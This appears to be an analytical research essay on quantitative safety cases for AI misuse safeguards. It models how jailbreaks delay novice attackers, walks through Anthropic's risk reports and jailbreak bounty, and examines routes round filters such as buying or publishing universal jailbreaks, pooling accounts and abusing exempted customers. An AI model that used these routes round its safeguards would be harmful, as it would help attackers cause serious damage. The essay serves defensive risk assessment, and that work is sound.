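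The test could make safeguards look weaker than they are. The developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, and a real novice can use only a few answers in that time because she has to act on them. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next patch. So during the test, the developer also patches after every three requests that a tester gets answered. This is fair only if novices can't use more than three answers a day, which is again an expert judgement.

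### From hours to expected harm

The *uplift model* turns these curves into a yearly risk. For any version of the assistant,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The assistant's uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the second term uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

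Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice could send r requests in time r/Q if the assistant had no safeguards, and needs extra time E(r) to evade them. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

so she reaches the same chance of success, only later.

The numbers in this example are invented. There are ten attempts a year, and a success causes $100 million of damage. The red team finds that for every day of useful work with the assistant, a novice loses two more days to the safeguards, so the work takes three times as long. With the unprotected assistant, she would have a 0.1% chance of success after ten days and a 2.5% chance after two months. With the protected assistant, she would need one month and six months to reach the same chances.

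| Time spent | Share of attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.60% | 3.70% | 0.85% |
| Expected damage per year | | $6.0 million | $37.0 million | $8.5 million |

The assistant adds $31 million a year without safeguards and $2.5 million with them. If the developer's threshold is $5 million, it can release the assistant only with safeguards.

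The answer depends heavily on a, the number of attempts, which the model holds fixed with or without the assistant. A helpful assistant might persuade more people to try. If attempts rose from 10 to 15, expected damage with the protected assistant would be $12.75 million, which is $6.75 million more than with no assistant and above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative. Choosing a higher a would not be enough here, because it would apply to both scenarios. With 15 attempts in each, the calculated uplift is only $3.75 million. The developer would need to estimate the number of attempts separately with and without the assistant.

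The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct the problem within a month if risk is forecast to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts to cause harm take so long. The argument doesn't work for harms that someone could cause within days or with a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

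### Later arguments that name an attacker

Anthropic's February report makes a similar argument about a real product. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the attackers it covers are individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic expects that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole domain without making the answers worse.

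The report considers several routes separately, including finding a jailbreak, buying one, stealing the weights and misusing a trusted customer's account. No contract that assumes working filters covers the last route, because Anthropic switches its filters off for some customers. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions.

Anthropic sets no limit on its attackers' hours or dollars and gives no probability of success. It judges the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible". The closest figure is an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreaks in the six months or more before the report, but it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately.

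Whether one day in five is acceptable depends on how fast an attacker can use the answers. An attacker who needs guidance every day will be stuck most of the time, but one who can collect a complete plan in one session needs only a single day. Anthropic says it can't be confident about this, and Clymer's limit of three useful answers a day depends on the same question. An experiment could help answer it by giving one group of novices a single day with an unprotected model and another group several weeks, then comparing their progress on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

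Anthropic also pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That is more than Clymer's novice has, so a seller could earn more by reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic than by selling it to one novice, though two novices paying $25,000 each would together pay more than Anthropic.

In August 2026, Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the first report had omitted the contractor platforms. The error was in the list of ways to reach the model, so better red-teaming of the filters would not have revealed it.

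The risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines its attacker more precisely, as a criminal group that has roughly the size and budget of RAND's OC3 and rents ransomware from another gang. A developer could use this description directly in a safety case but would still have to add limits on requests and on access to the model.

### From one attacker to a thousand

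A low risk per attacker can still mean a high overall risk, because risk adds up across attackers just as it does across one person's repeated attempts. If 1,000 independent attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the supplier must limit each attacker's chance to about 0.001%. Testing that directly would take about 300,000 failed attempts, each using the full budget. At 100 hours per attempt, this is about 17,000 years of full-time work.

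If instead the attackers all succeed or all fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 0.1%, but in that case all 1,000 succeed. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Clymer's model would give both the same expected damage, although a government might worry much more about a thousand successes at once.

Sharing also raises the average number of successes. If the 1,000 attackers search independently but the first to succeed publishes the jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that all of them get it, unless the supplier patches it in time. The average then rises from one to about 632. A guarantee for each attacker working alone therefore needs a limit on how long a published jailbreak keeps working. Pooling accounts has a similar effect, since it lets a group exceed the request limit that each member obeys.

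### Objections to claims graded by effort

A supplier usually can't tell which class an attacker belongs to, because nobody can see from a new account whether its owner has $500 or the backing of a government. Anthropic makes a related point about hacking requests, which is that whether the work is legitimate or harmful often depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.

The contract doesn't depend on recognising the attacker, because the supplier can count requests without knowing who sends them. The safety case is harder because it needs an estimate of how many attackers fall inside and outside the class. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals who abused AI, but such reports can include only attackers who were caught. Records from different companies are also hard to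 combine. Zhang notes that STIX, a common format for sharing information about attackers, has labels for their type and sophistication but was not designed as a graded scale. A developer should therefore recalculate the risk with several very different numbers of attackers and report whether its conclusion changes.

The red team may also have missed an attack that needs few resources. CNAS gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which came in February 2026, a month after Anthropic's defences had held for 1,700 hours.

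Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a filter with looser settings. This helps if real attackers work harder than the testers, but it helps less if they think of something completely different. Clymer's simulation of a sudden collapse is a better reply because it doesn't assume that the red team has found everything. But it assumes that the developer hears about the new jailbreak. In the example, the developer has three months before the risk crosses the threshold and needs one month to respond, so a jailbreak that criminals kept secret for four months would defeat the plan.

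Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They add that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. This is a sensible standard for researchers who propose a new defence.

It is too strict for estimating risk. In the invented example, a novice can get past every safeguard, yet the delay cuts the added damage from $31 million to $2.5 million a year because many novices give up before they succeed. Successful attacks also differ in severity. In Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects it. However, the reduction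 in damage in the example depends on the safeguards delaying every novice. If the first novice to succeed published her method and the developer didn't patch it, the others would lose almost no time and most of the benefit would disappear.

The hardest objection to answer is that the most dangerous attackers may be more capable than any bound a company can afford to test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives each of 99 novices an extra 0.1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. It also raises one expert team's chance of causing $10 billion of damage from 20% to 21%. The novices add $9.9 million of expected damage and the team adds $100 million. A safety case about novices would cover only about 9% of the added risk, even if every number in it were right.

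A developer can make a separate inability case for such teams. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help well-resourced groups create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Its filters did not cover everything such a group might ask, partly because broader filters could obstruct useful life-sciences research. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its models might give the relevant attackers significant help. It had meanwhile changed its threshold from models that "significantly help" such attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. An inability case gets weaker as models become more capable, and safeguards tested against novices can't replace it.

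In its safety roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current tests can simulate. It hopes to build a largely automated red team that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined, and eventually to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Until a developer can run such tests, it has no measured bound for these attackers. The developer can still reserve the most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers, but then it has to protect those customers' accounts and its own model weights from the same attackers.
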